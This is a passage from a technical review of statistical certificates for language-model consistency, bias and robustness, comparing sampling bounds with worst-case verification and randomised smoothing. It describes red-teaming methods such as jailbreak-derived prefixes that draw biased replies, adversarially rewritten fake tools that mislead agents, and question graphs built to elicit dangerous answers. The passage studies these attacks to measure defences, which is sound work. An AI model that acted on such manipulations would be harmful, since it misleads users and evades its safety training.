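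The same assumption would let a consistency certificate for one anchor prompt apply to others. If the generator is closed, it produces the same variants from any wording it could have generated, so the pairwise rate is the same whichever of those wordings is the anchor, though the anchor rate could still differ.

A generator that rejects copies of its input, as this one does, cannot be exactly closed. If it can turn wording x into wording y, closedness requires it to produce y from y equally often, but it never returns its input. The gap from exact closedness is at least the probability that two independent paraphrases of x are identical, which can be substantial for short questions.

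There is also experimental evidence against the assumption that a paraphrase generator is closed. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The texts settled into two alternating groups, with each paraphrase resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means that texts two rounds apart are identical, six models scored between 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5-7B) on English sentences. Paraphrases of a text in one group therefore tend to fall in the other, whereas a closed generator would give both groups the same paraphrases. The researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which probably made the cycles more regular than random sampling would, but the pattern persisted when they raised the temperature or switched models between rounds.

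A tester could build a generator that is closed by design. It would first reduce the prompt to its facts (departure 14:10, arrival 16:45, asks for the duration) and then write a wording from those facts alone. As long as every wording reduces to the same facts, the generator produces the same distribution of wordings whichever one it starts from.

Xin and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the paraphrases of a question and the paraphrases of its paraphrase. If the method uses m paraphrases, rewording changes the probability that the answer set contains the right answer by at most mε. With six paraphrases, keeping the loss below 5 percentage points requires ε below 0.83%. Because their own program may not meet even this version, they measured what happened to a 90% target when a separate program reworded the test questions:

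| Benchmark | Answer sets containing the right answer | Distance between score distributions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5% | 0.059 |
| CosmosQA | 89.1% | 0.052 |
| HellaSwag | 89.5% | 0.084 |
| HaluDialogue | 87.6% | 0.135 |
| HaluSummarization | 93.1% | 0.085 |

The last column is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the scores of the right answers before and after rewording. It is a poor guide to the error, because MMLU lost the most coverage although its distance was among the smallest, and on HaluSummarization coverage went up. The distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions at any score, while coverage depends only on how many scores cross the cut-off. These figures are averages of three runs. The main comparison in the same paper gives 92.1% for MMLU, so the effect of rewording seems to vary between runs or set-ups.

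Total variation distance has the same weakness for consistency, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of wordings, and the difference may be smaller for the set that the target model answers inconsistently. A tester who can collect wordings from real users will usually learn more by running the target model on them than by estimating how far they are from the generator's. If the model is consistent on all 59 wordings in a random sample of what users write, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence, without a transfer rule, that it is inconsistent on at most 5% of users' wordings.

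## Certificates over inserted context

Paraphrase certificates depend on a generator whose probabilities testers usually can't compute. A tester can avoid this problem by changing only the text around the question. A short program can choose that text at random, so the tester knows how likely every variant is.

### Writing the distribution as a program

Suppose a tester writes 40 irrelevant sentences about the station, such as the café's closing time, and a program inserts two different ones in random order before the train question. The program can produce 40 × 39 = 1,560 prompts, all equally likely. If the target model's answers are deterministic, the tester can run all 1,560 and get the exact inconsistency rate, so no confidence level is needed. If the program inserts five sentences instead of two, there are about 79 million possible prompts, so the tester has to sample. Fifty comparisons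 with no inconsistencies then give the usual 5.8% upper limit on the inconsistency rate.

Known probabilities also make it easier to apply the results to another distribution. Suppose the program inserts only one sentence, and 10 of the 40 sentences are about food. The tester learns that 40% of the notices users see are about food, compared with 25% in the sample. To match what users see, each food sentence should be 1.6 times as likely as it was in the program, and each other sentence 0.8 times as likely. Rejection sampling does this by keeping all the food variants and half of the others, which is 62.5% of the sample on average.

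Inserted text can change the right answer even though the question keeps its wording, as "The 14:10 is running 20 minutes late" would. Reading the 40 sentences once catches most such problems, but it can miss sentences that change the answer only in combination, such as "This train goes to Ashby" and "Clocks in Ashby are an hour ahead."

Lumos, the language that Chaudhary and colleagues built for writing prompt distributions, is designed for programs of this kind. Each run of a Lumos program produces one observation. The program samples items from a graph, fits them into a template, sends the resulting prompts to the target model and checks whether a condition is true or false. Lumos runs the program as many times as the tester asks and passes the results to a statistical method such as Clopper-Pearson. Calls to the target model took 99% of the computing time, so sampling the graph adds very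 little.

Each run starts from the same state, so the observations are independent and have the same distribution, as long as any outside tool, such as a judge model, meets two conditions:

- **It must be stateless.** A judge model needs a fresh session for every run, and no tool may reuse saved replies.
- **It must be immutable.** The same input must always give the same distribution of outputs, so an update to the judge halfway through would break the guarantee.

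Within a run, later steps can depend on earlier ones.

The final condition determines what a Lumos certificate covers. For the train question, it would check whether the answers with and without the inserted sentences match, so the certificate would be about agreement. A condition that checks a single reply gives a certificate about a property of individual replies. Most of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples are of this second type. In one, they gave driving scenes to the vision-language model Qwen-VL and found, with high confidence, that its responses were incorrect and unsafe at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

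A Lumos program can also call an outside tool to paraphrase the prompt. Lumos checks only that the tool returns text, so if the tool is a language model, the probabilities of its paraphrases are again unknown and the paraphrases may again change the prompt's meaning.

### LLMCert-B step by step

LLMCert-B, the bias certificate by Chaudhary and colleagues, uses inserted text to test whether a model treats two groups alike. Each test starts from two prompts that are identical except for a demographic term. The term must be irrelevant to the right answer, which rules out questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. The researchers made 250 pairs from BOLD, a collection of partial sentences about professions, asking the model to complete each sentence once about a man and once about a woman. Another 48 pairs use statements of racial stereotypes from the DecodingTrust benchmark.

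Each certificate covers one pair of prompts, q1 and q2:

1. Draw a random prefix c and put it in front of both prompts.
2. Send the two prompts to the target model separately.
3. Pass both replies to a detector, a program that decides whether they show bias.
4. Do this for 50 independently drawn prefixes and compute a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of unbiased pairs.

The interval bounds the probability, over random prefixes, that the detector finds no bias between f(c + q1) and f(c + q2). Subtracting this probability from 1 gives an inconsistency rate, with the detector as the comparison rule. The certificate is relational because showing a difference in treatment requires comparing two replies.

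This rate differs from the anchor rate, which would compare f(c + q1) with f(q1) to see whether the prefix changes the answer. If a prefix makes the model insult men and women equally, the replies are inconsistent under the anchor rate but not under LLMCert-B's. A model can therefore have a perfect bias certificate even if inserted text changes its replies completely.

The two prompts share a prefix so that any difference between the replies can't come from different prefixes, but it can still come from random sampling. Chaudhary and colleagues ran each pair five times without a prefix, which gives a partial check. For every model, the detector found bias in fewer than 1% of the gender pairs, so chance differences are rare without a prefix. They may be more common after a provoking prefix.

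Chaudhary and colleagues drew prefixes from three families:

- **Random** prefixes are strings of tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so they are nearly always gibberish.
- **Mixture** prefixes are random variations on known jailbreaks, which are texts that people wrote to get around a model's safety training.
- **Soft** prefixes are random variations on the numerical form that a jailbreak takes inside the model. Making them requires access to the model's internals, so they could be used only on the five open models.

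### What the bias certificates show

The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe current ones. The table gives average lower and upper limits, not 95% intervals, for the percentage of unbiased pairs.

| Model | Gender, random | Gender, mixture | Gender, soft | Race, random | Race, mixture | Race, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93–100 | 90–99 | 73–89 | 85–97 | 92–100 | 88–97 |
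| Vicuna 13B | 93–100 | 93–100 | 92–100 | 71–92 | 92–100 | 51–78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92–100 | 92–100 | 93–100 | 79–96 | 92–100 | 92–100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 93–100 | 91–100 | 93–100 | 92–100 | 93–100 | 93–100 |
| Mistral 7B | 92–100 | 22–42 | 30–52 | 91–100 | 85–99 | 46–73 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92–100 | 60–83 | – | 92–100 | 73–93 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 92–100 | 44–67 | – | 93–100 | 66–88 | – |
| GPT-4 | 92–100 | 80–96 | – | 93–100 | 93–100 | – |
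| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93–100 | 92–100 | – | 93–100 | 93–100 | – |

The clearest result is that some models gave biased answers only when a prefix was added to the prompt. With no prefix, the detector found 100% of Mistral's gender pairs unbiased, but with mixture prefixes the lower and upper limits on the unbiased rate averaged 22% and 42%. Mistral's behaviour also varied a lot between pairs. If every pair had an unbiased rate of about 32%, each interval would be about 27 points wide, but the average width is 20. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so many of the individual rates must have been close to one of those extremes.

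The GPT-4 results support sampling from a distribution, because a test with one fixed prompt would have missed the bias that random variations revealed. With the main jailbreak in its original form, 99.9% of GPT-4's gender pairs were unbiased. With random variations on jailbreaks, the average limits fell to 80% and 96%.

Random prefixes had little effect. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude from the race results for Vicuna 13B that even incoherent text can make a model biased, but the prefixes may have contributed nothing. With no prefix, only 88.7% of the model's pairs were unbiased, which is between its average lower and upper bounds for random prefixes, 71% and 92%.

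The detector for the gender pairs agreed with people in only 76% of cases. The effect on the certificate depends on the type of mistake. If people judged half of the cases biased and every disagreement was a bias that the detector missed, it missed 48% of biased pairs. When the detector finds no bias in 50 observations, the certificate's upper bound on the detected rate is 7.1%, but the true rate could be as high as 7.1% / 0.52 = 13.7%.

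If every disagreement was a false alarm, the detector would flag 48% of unbiased pairs. It flagged roughly two-thirds of Mistral's pairs with mixture prefixes, so more than a third would still be biased. False alarms were also very rare without prefixes. The conclusion that provoking prefixes expose bias in Mistral therefore holds despite the detector's errors, but the exact rate is uncertain.

High scores are harder to interpret, because a refusal counts as unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues report that Llama, Claude and, on the race prompts, GPT-4 often refused to respond. A score near 100% may mean that a model treats both groups alike when it answers, or that it rarely answers. The certificates therefore can't rank the highest-scoring models, but they support the claim that, on the gender prompts, it was much easier to elicit biased responses from Mistral and GPT-3.5 than from Claude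 3.5 Sonnet.

### Correct answers amid distracting text

Other certificates over inserted context check whether each reply is correct. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), later published as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), certifies how well a model answers questions about text in its prompt when that text includes distracting material.

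They build the prompts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store entities as nodes and the relations between them as links. The Lumos version for medicine uses PrimeKG, a graph with over 100,000 nodes and about 4 million links, and adds context and distractor options to the question. A simplified program from the Lumos paper shows how a graph becomes a question:

1. Pick a drug at random.
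2. Pick a disease that the drug treats.
3. Pick a disease for which the drug is contraindicated, meaning that it could do harm.
4. Fill in the template "Which drug treats {dis1} and is contraindicated for {dis2}?"

The tester can calculate how likely each set of choices is. Suppose there are 2,000 drugs and all choices are uniform. A drug that treats four diseases and is contraindicated for five leads to 20 questions, each with a probability of 1 in 40,000. A drug with only one of each leads to a single question with a probability of 1 in 2,000, which makes it 20 times as likely as each of the first drug's questions. These probabilities aren't necessarily realistic, since doctors presumably ask more often about common drugs. Lumos lets the tester correct for this by assigning different weights to the nodes.

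The certificate bounds the probability of a correct answer, and correctness is a property of each reply alone. An early version of the work, *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, reports that among Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models, those with more parameters did better.

A high rate of correct answers also limits inconsistency if each question has only one right answer, because two correct replies must agree. If a model answers a question correctly in at least 90% of random contexts, its replies in two independently drawn contexts disagree at most 19% of the time. If the 90% is instead an average over random questions, the 19% limit applies to the average disagreement over those questions. A low rate of correct answers doesn't show inconsistency, since a model can be consistently wrong.

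### Choosing a tool from a changing list

AI agents often choose tools by reading their names and descriptions, and in an open registry anyone can add an entry. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) treat these entries as the inserted context. The user's request stays the same within each trial while misleading tools appear on the list.

The agent has 300 real tools. A search program shortlists the 10 that best match the request, and a language model picks one. In each trial, Gemma-3 4B writes five fake tools, which have names and descriptions but no working function. After seeing which tool the agent picked, Gemma writes five replacements, and this continues for 10 rounds. A trial succeeds only if a judge model accepts the agent's choice in every round. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each type of fake tool and computed a one-sided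 95% upper limit on the success rate.

This generator uses a language model to write the text, so its variants do not have simple, known probabilities like those of the program that inserts station notices. It also steers its output towards whatever misled the agent in the previous round. The certificate is still valid because the steering happens within a trial and every trial starts afresh. The variant distribution therefore covers whole sequences of 10 rounds.

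For Llama 3.1 8B as the agent's language model, the upper limits on the success rate were:

| Type of fake tool | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Looks more authoritative than the real one | 50% | 20% |
| Near-duplicate that crowds out the real one | 55% | 20% |
| Asks for more privileges than the user has | 77% | 65% |
| Contains text that triggers a refusal | 79% | 73% |
| Serves a related but different purpose | – | 75% |

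With no fake tools, the agent chose correctly 77% of the time in a single round. Comparing this with the 10-round figures exaggerates the effect of the fake tools, because one mistake in 10 rounds fails the trial. Even without fake tools, the success rate over 10 rounds would probably be below 77%, since the model ran at temperature 0.7. The limits of 73% and 75% are therefore weak evidence of harm from the last two types. The limits of 50% and 55% after one round are much better evidence, because the 77% baseline also covers one round.

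Yeon and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the generator's feedback. For authoritative-looking tools, two samplers that didn't use the agent's earlier choices gave limits of 37% and 43% instead of 20%. But for tools with a related purpose, these samplers gave limits of 89% and 93%, well above the agent's accuracy with no fake tools. Yeon and colleagues may not have counted success the same way for every sampler, so the size of the feedback effect is uncertain.

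The judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. An upper limit on success can be too low if the judge rejects good choices. If all the disagreements were of this type, the 20% limits would rise to roughly 27%, still far below 77%.

Yeon and colleagues also tested an agent whose shortlist always included a suitable tool. Its accuracy was 95% without fake tools, but the upper limit on its accuracy was 43% when authoritative-looking fakes were present, so better search alone would not solve the problem. The most effective of five defences raised the upper limit from 20% to 30% for authoritative-looking tools and from 20% to 45% for near-duplicates. Showing that a defence makes an agent reliable would require a lower limit on success, which this certificate doesn't provide.

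This certificate also scores each choice on its own, so it counts a wrong choice as a failure even if the agent would have made it without any fake tools. The experiment already records which tool the agent picks from the original list, because the generator uses that tool as a template. Comparing later choices with that first choice would give an anchor rate, which measures how often the fake tools change the agent's choice.

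### Earlier turns as context

In a conversation, the context of each question includes the earlier questions and the model's replies. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies how often a conversation includes a dangerous reply from the model. The method uses a graph of questions meant to elicit harmful information, with links between questions of similar meaning. A random process then moves from one question to the next.

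The conversations come from three distributions. One picks questions at random from the graph, another follows the graph's links, and the third adapts to whether the model has just refused to answer. In the Lumos version, a conversation passes only if a judge accepts every reply. Each conversation counts as one observation.

The worst model had a certified lower bound of 70% on the probability of a catastrophic reply. If the sample were 50 conversations, at least 42 would have to be harmful to give a two-sided 95% interval with a lower end of 70%. The figure applies to conversations built from questions chosen to cause harm, so it is weak evidence about ordinary users.

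One harmful conversation is enough to show that a model can fail this test, so the certificate doesn't measure agreement between replies. A tester could use the same method to certify consistency by asking the train question at the end of random conversations about other subjects. The tester would compare each answer with a fresh answer to the question asked on its own, which gives an anchor rate with the conversation as the inserted context. The random conversations would include the model's own earlier replies, so the tester could no longer calculate the probability of each variant from the program alone.

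## How sampling certificates differ from worst-case proofs

A certificate leaves room for exceptions, and a worst-case proof doesn't. For the train question, the two claims would be:

- Worst-case proof: for every variant in the set S, the target model's answer agrees with its answer to the anchor prompt.
- Certificate: with 95% confidence, the two answers agree for all variants except a share p of the generator's probability, at most.

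A worst-case proof treats rare and common wordings of a prompt alike, so it doesn't need a probability distribution over variants. A sampling certificate depends on the distribution from which the variants are drawn, and it doesn't identify which variants get inconsistent answers.

| | Worst-case proof | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input in the set, and none outside it | All but a share p of one distribution |
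| Access needed | The model's weights, or its reply to every input in the set | Replies to a sample of inputs |
| Cost | Grows steeply with the size of the model or the set | About 3/p clean comparisons at 95% confidence |
| One counterexample | Refutes the claim | Raises the limit if it is in the sample, and otherwise changes nothing |

Verification programs use the last row directly. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that these programs search for an input that violates the property, and the property holds if no such input can exist. For a certificate, one inconsistency among 1,000 comparisons raises the upper limit from 0.30% to 0.47%. If a user finds an inconsistent wording after the tester has published the certificate, that doesn't contradict the certificate, which already allowed for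 some inconsistent wordings.

### Repeated and adversarial use

After 1,000 consistent comparisons, the one-sided upper limit on the inconsistency rate is 0.30%. If the true rate is that high, a user who draws 1,000 more variants from the same generator has a 95% chance of finding at least one inconsistency. At that rate, a service that answers a million such prompts a day would give about 3,000 inconsistent answers.

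The true rate may be much lower. Let x be the probability that 1,000 comparisons are all consistent. The probability that the tester's 1,000 comparisons are all consistent but at least one of the user's 1,000 is not is x(1 − x), which is at most 25% whatever the rate is. If the tester draws 7,000 variants instead, that probability is at most 4.9%.

These calculations assume that the user draws from the generator's distribution, which isn't true of someone who searches for bad wordings. Suppose one in 100,000 of the generator's variants changes the answer. A sample of 1,000 will miss them all 99% of the time, and the 0.30% limit will be correct. But a person who wants the wrong answer can keep trying wordings until one works and then use it every time. The certificate doesn't cover that person's inconsistency rate, which is 100%.

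A tester can include the search in what they sample, as Yeon and colleagues did when they let a model rewrite fake tools over ten rounds. The bound then covers that search procedure, but not a more effective or longer one.

### Why verifiers lose precision

Most research on worst-case proofs for neural networks concerns local robustness, the claim that a classifier gives the same class to every input within a small distance ε of a given one. There are too many such inputs to try, so the verifier works with ranges. It starts with the range of each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each later value. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the claim holds for the whole region.

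The ranges are usually wider than they need to be. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, then adds the two results. The sum is always 2·x1, so it lies between −2 and 2. But y1 and y2 each range from −2 to 2, so a program that treats them as unrelated gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum.

This excess compounds from layer to layer. Better methods track how each number depends on the inputs, which takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced part of that tracking with simple ranges to split the work between two processors. This changed the output bounds by less than a ten-millionth on a network described as 256×2 (two layers of 256 units), by up to 5.6 on a 256×4 network, and by up to 792 on a 256×6 network. All of these bounds were correct, but a bound that is off by 792 is almost certainly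 too loose to show which class has the highest score.

When the ranges are too wide, the verifier returns "unknown". It can divide the region into pieces and try again, but verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Language models are much larger than these networks, and outsiders often can't get the weights. Chaudhary and colleagues use sampling in LLMCert-B because existing verifiers need the weights and become too imprecise on large models to give conclusive results. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that these verifiers also assume a fixed output for each input, whereas a language model picks tokens at random and feeds them back into itself. Their own method, BEAVER, handles models with up to 70 billion parameters, but its guarantees are certain only for the replies to each individual prompt, and it samples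 the prompts.

Text causes a further difficulty because it can't vary by small amounts. A language model turns each token into an embedding, whose numbers a verifier can vary, but no words lie between "leaves" and "departs". *S-GBT* (2026) describes an approach that encloses a set of rewritten texts in a box and computes ranges for the whole box at once. If ten words have five alternatives each, a single calculation can cover nearly ten million texts. But the box also contains points that correspond to no text, and the verifier has to prove the claim for those too. Adding one word near the start of a prompt requires an even wider box because every later word moves to a new position.

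### The largest language models so far

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model verified this way from input to output. BEAVER's smallest model is about 32 times larger. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in a prompt's embeddings vary by up to ε and tried to prove that the most likely next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same. They also ran an attack that searches for a change within ε that alters the token. The share of prompts on which the attack fails is an upper limit on the share that any correct verifier could certify.

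| ε | Prompts certified | Prompts on which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 50 prompts. The method is fast, taking about 22 seconds per prompt, but the regions it covers are too small. By the paper's calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No region in the table contains a second prompt, so these proofs don't cover any rewording.

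These certificates also depend partly on sampling. To limit how far the less likely tokens could rise, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the model's final internal state moved under 20 random changes and doubled the result. In earlier drafts they multiplied it by 1.5, and the attack broke two certified cases. Doubling removed these errors, but a safety factor chosen this way is not a proof. A strict formula exists, but on a small four-layer model it gave a bound at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

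On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method was tested only on certifying which token an attention head in one early layer gives the most weight to. It succeeded in 41% of cases, whereas the attack failed in 91%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues covered real paraphrases in one experiment, on the 4.4-million-parameter BERT-tiny. The region contained five paraphrases of a sentence and all mixtures of the paraphrases' embeddings, and was up to 3,500 times as wide as the regions above. The paraphrases had to have the same number of tokens, and the certified property was again about attention, not the model's answer. Checking whether the model's answers to five paraphrases agree takes only five runs.

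Other researchers narrow the claim instead of the region. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a solver-checked result at GPT-2 scale about closing quotation marks. The result applies to a circuit the researchers constructed, not to the mechanism in the original model, and the paper reports a counterexample just outside the declared set of prompts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) relate language models to an older class of mathematical machines that already has verification tools. This could eventually allow more to be proved, though they acknowledge the computational difficulties.

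### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses samples to reach a conclusion about every input in a region, including inputs that an attacker chooses. It can do this because it certifies a modified model that takes a vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the most scalable certification method. The image version adds random noise to the pixels. A common text version hides words:

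1. Pick s of the prompt's n words at random, keep them, and replace the others with a mask.
2. Ask the model for its answer to what is left.
3. Repeat this many times. The smoothed model's answer is the one with the most votes.
4. Use the votes to compute a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the winning answer's probability.
5. Find the largest number of changed words that could not overturn the majority. This number is the certified radius.

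Suppose an attacker changes d words. If all of them happen to be hidden, the model sees exactly the same text as before and votes the same way. The probability that at least one changed word stays visible is:

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

Changing d words can therefore shift the winning answer's probability by at most Δ. If there are only two possible answers, the winning answer stays the same as long as its probability minus Δ is above 50%.

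If each vote keeps 4 random words of a 20-word review and 920 of 1,000 votes are "positive", the lower limit on that answer's probability is about 90%. The chance that a vote includes a changed word, Δ, is 20% for one changed word, 37% for two and 51% for three. Subtracting these from 90% leaves 70%, 53% and 39%. Only the first two are above 50%, so the radius is two. With 95% confidence, the smoothed model will answer "positive" for every version of the review with at most two changed words. The 95% applies only to the lower limit estimated from votes on the original review. If that limit is correct, the result holds for all of those versions.

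The method needs to hide most of the words. If each vote kept 10 of the 20 words, a single changed word would be visible half the time, and 90% minus 50% leaves 40%, which is too little to certify anything. But a model that sees fewer words answers less reliably. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls this the fundamental trade-off of the approach, and notes that an ordinary model, which sees every word, gets no certified radius.

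A review may contain several words that reveal its tone, but every fact in the train question is needed to answer it. If each vote kept 4 of the question's 14 words, only 6.6% of votes would include both times. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, smoothing also requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. The guarantee applies only to the voting model, so a company that deploys the original model to save money doesn't get it.

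### Paraphrases and the radius

A radius counted in words relies on comparing two texts position by position. This suits an attacker who swaps a few words, but not a person who rephrases a sentence. Swapping the two sentences of the train question gives "How long is the journey? A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45." The words are the same, but each of the 14 positions now holds a different word, so the distance is 14. The earlier paraphrase, "How long does a train take if it departs at 14:10 and gets in at 16:45?", has 16 words, so its distance from the original isn't defined. Adding "Please" to the start of a prompt shifts every word after it.

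The region also includes texts that it shouldn't. Changing 14:10 to 15:10 changes one word, so a smoothed model with a radius of one would still have to answer "2 hours 35 minutes", which would now be wrong.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to large language models that researchers can only query. A language model first ranks the input words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them. A program then replaces some of the remaining words at random with synonyms instead of masks. An embedding model groups the resulting texts by meaning, and only those in the largest group count towards the vote.

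They tested it with GPT-3.5 on 2,000 inputs from each of three datasets, with 1,000 altered texts per input and 95% confidence. The table gives the average certified radius in words:

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | AG News (topics) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK (masks only) | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise (a language model fills in the masks) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
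| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT beats both earlier methods on every dataset. It is also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it looks up synonyms instead of asking a language model for them. Most of the improvement in radius over SelfDenoise comes from the synonyms, and clustering adds only 0.07 to 0.13 words. Even the best average radii are small. On GSM8K, the radius varies between questions by slightly more than its average, so it is probably zero for many of them.

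The guarantee is also weaker than the definition of the radius implies. The proof multiplies Δ by a factor γ, which lowers the limit on how much changed words can shift the vote. γ is defined as a worst case over all the changed texts, but an appendix to the 2025 version of *CluCERT* estimates it from the original text alone, under an independence assumption. The paper's description of the result as "a practical certificate" is fair.

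Replacing masks with synonyms weakens the argument further. The argument requires the altered text to be identical whenever the changed words are among those replaced. This is true of masks, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so "15:10" and "14:10" needn't lead to the same text. That may explain how a mathematics question can have a positive radius even though changing one number changes the right answer. The radius also applies to the shortened input, and changing a word in the full prompt could alter which words the first step keeps. Clustering uses the whole batch, so the surviving votes are no longer the independent draws that the Clopper-Pearson limit requires.

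### Checking every variant

When the set of variants is small enough, a tester can run all of it. A multiple-choice question with four options has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Under deterministic decoding, the tester asks the model the question in each order and checks that it always picks the same option, comparing the option's text because its letter changes with the order. If all 24 answers agree, the test is a worst-case proof that the model's answer to that question is the same in every order. This proof requires neither the model's weights nor a confidence level.

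Sampling would be a poor choice here. After 24 consistent random draws, which would include some repeats, the upper limit on the rate of bad orders is still 11.7%. If one of the 24 orders were bad, the rate would be 4.2%, and ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 71 consistent draws, about three times as many calls as checking all 24 orders.

Exhaustive testing becomes less practical as the set of variants grows. Five options have 120 possible orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. A tester who sees only the model's replies must try every variant to prove that all are consistent, because the model might change its answer on the one that the tester skipped. Even 95% confidence that no variant is bad requires trying 95% of them. For the roughly 79 million prompts that put five of 40 station notices before the train question, that is 75 million calls. Showing with 95% confidence that the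 inconsistency rate is below 1% takes 299 randomly sampled calls, provided that none gives an inconsistent answer.

The two methods can also be combined. A tester can draw 59 questions at random and check all 24 orders of each, which takes 1,416 calls. If no question's answer changes with the order, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the questions in the population keep the same answer in all 24 orders.

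Exhaustive checking depends on the model giving the same reply each time, which a shared server doesn't guarantee even at temperature 0. The tester should control the server or treat the result as a claim only about the replies received. At higher temperatures, the tester has to sample the replies to each order or compute limits for them, as BEAVER does.

### The case for each guarantee

The main argument for proofs is that they hold no matter who chooses the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin are concerned with self-driving cars, aircraft software and medical diagnosis, where an ordinary test checks particular inputs and establishes nothing about the others. Wadhwa and colleagues add that samples rarely include unlikely events, and that two runs of the same evaluation can lead to different conclusions about a model's safety.

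The chance that a sampling certificate is false is easy to reduce. Lowering it from 5% to one in a million raises the number of comparisons needed for a 1% limit, none of which may show an inconsistency, from 299 to 1,375. The share p that the certificate leaves out is much harder to remove. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to remove it, because prompts are so diverse that some will always draw a biased reply, and that it is more useful to measure how often this happens. Similarly, any rich set of paraphrases will probably include some that draw inconsistent answers. If so, even a perfect verifier could only return a counterexample, which testers can often find more easily by trying prompts.

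Sampling also works on any model that answers queries, and the number of comparisons it needs doesn't depend on the model's size. Sampling can use the kinds of rewording that people produce, whereas the GPT-2 proofs cover none of these.

One argument for worst-case proofs is that an average doesn't show which users get the failures. If the model's replies are deterministic, then even at an inconsistency rate of 0.3%, a user whose usual phrasing triggers an inconsistent answer gets one every time, and the certificate doesn't identify the phrasing the company needs to fix. This is a good reason to check known wordings individually. A railway that offers 20 preset questions on its website can test all 20 for each journey and use a sampling certificate for questions that passengers type themselves.
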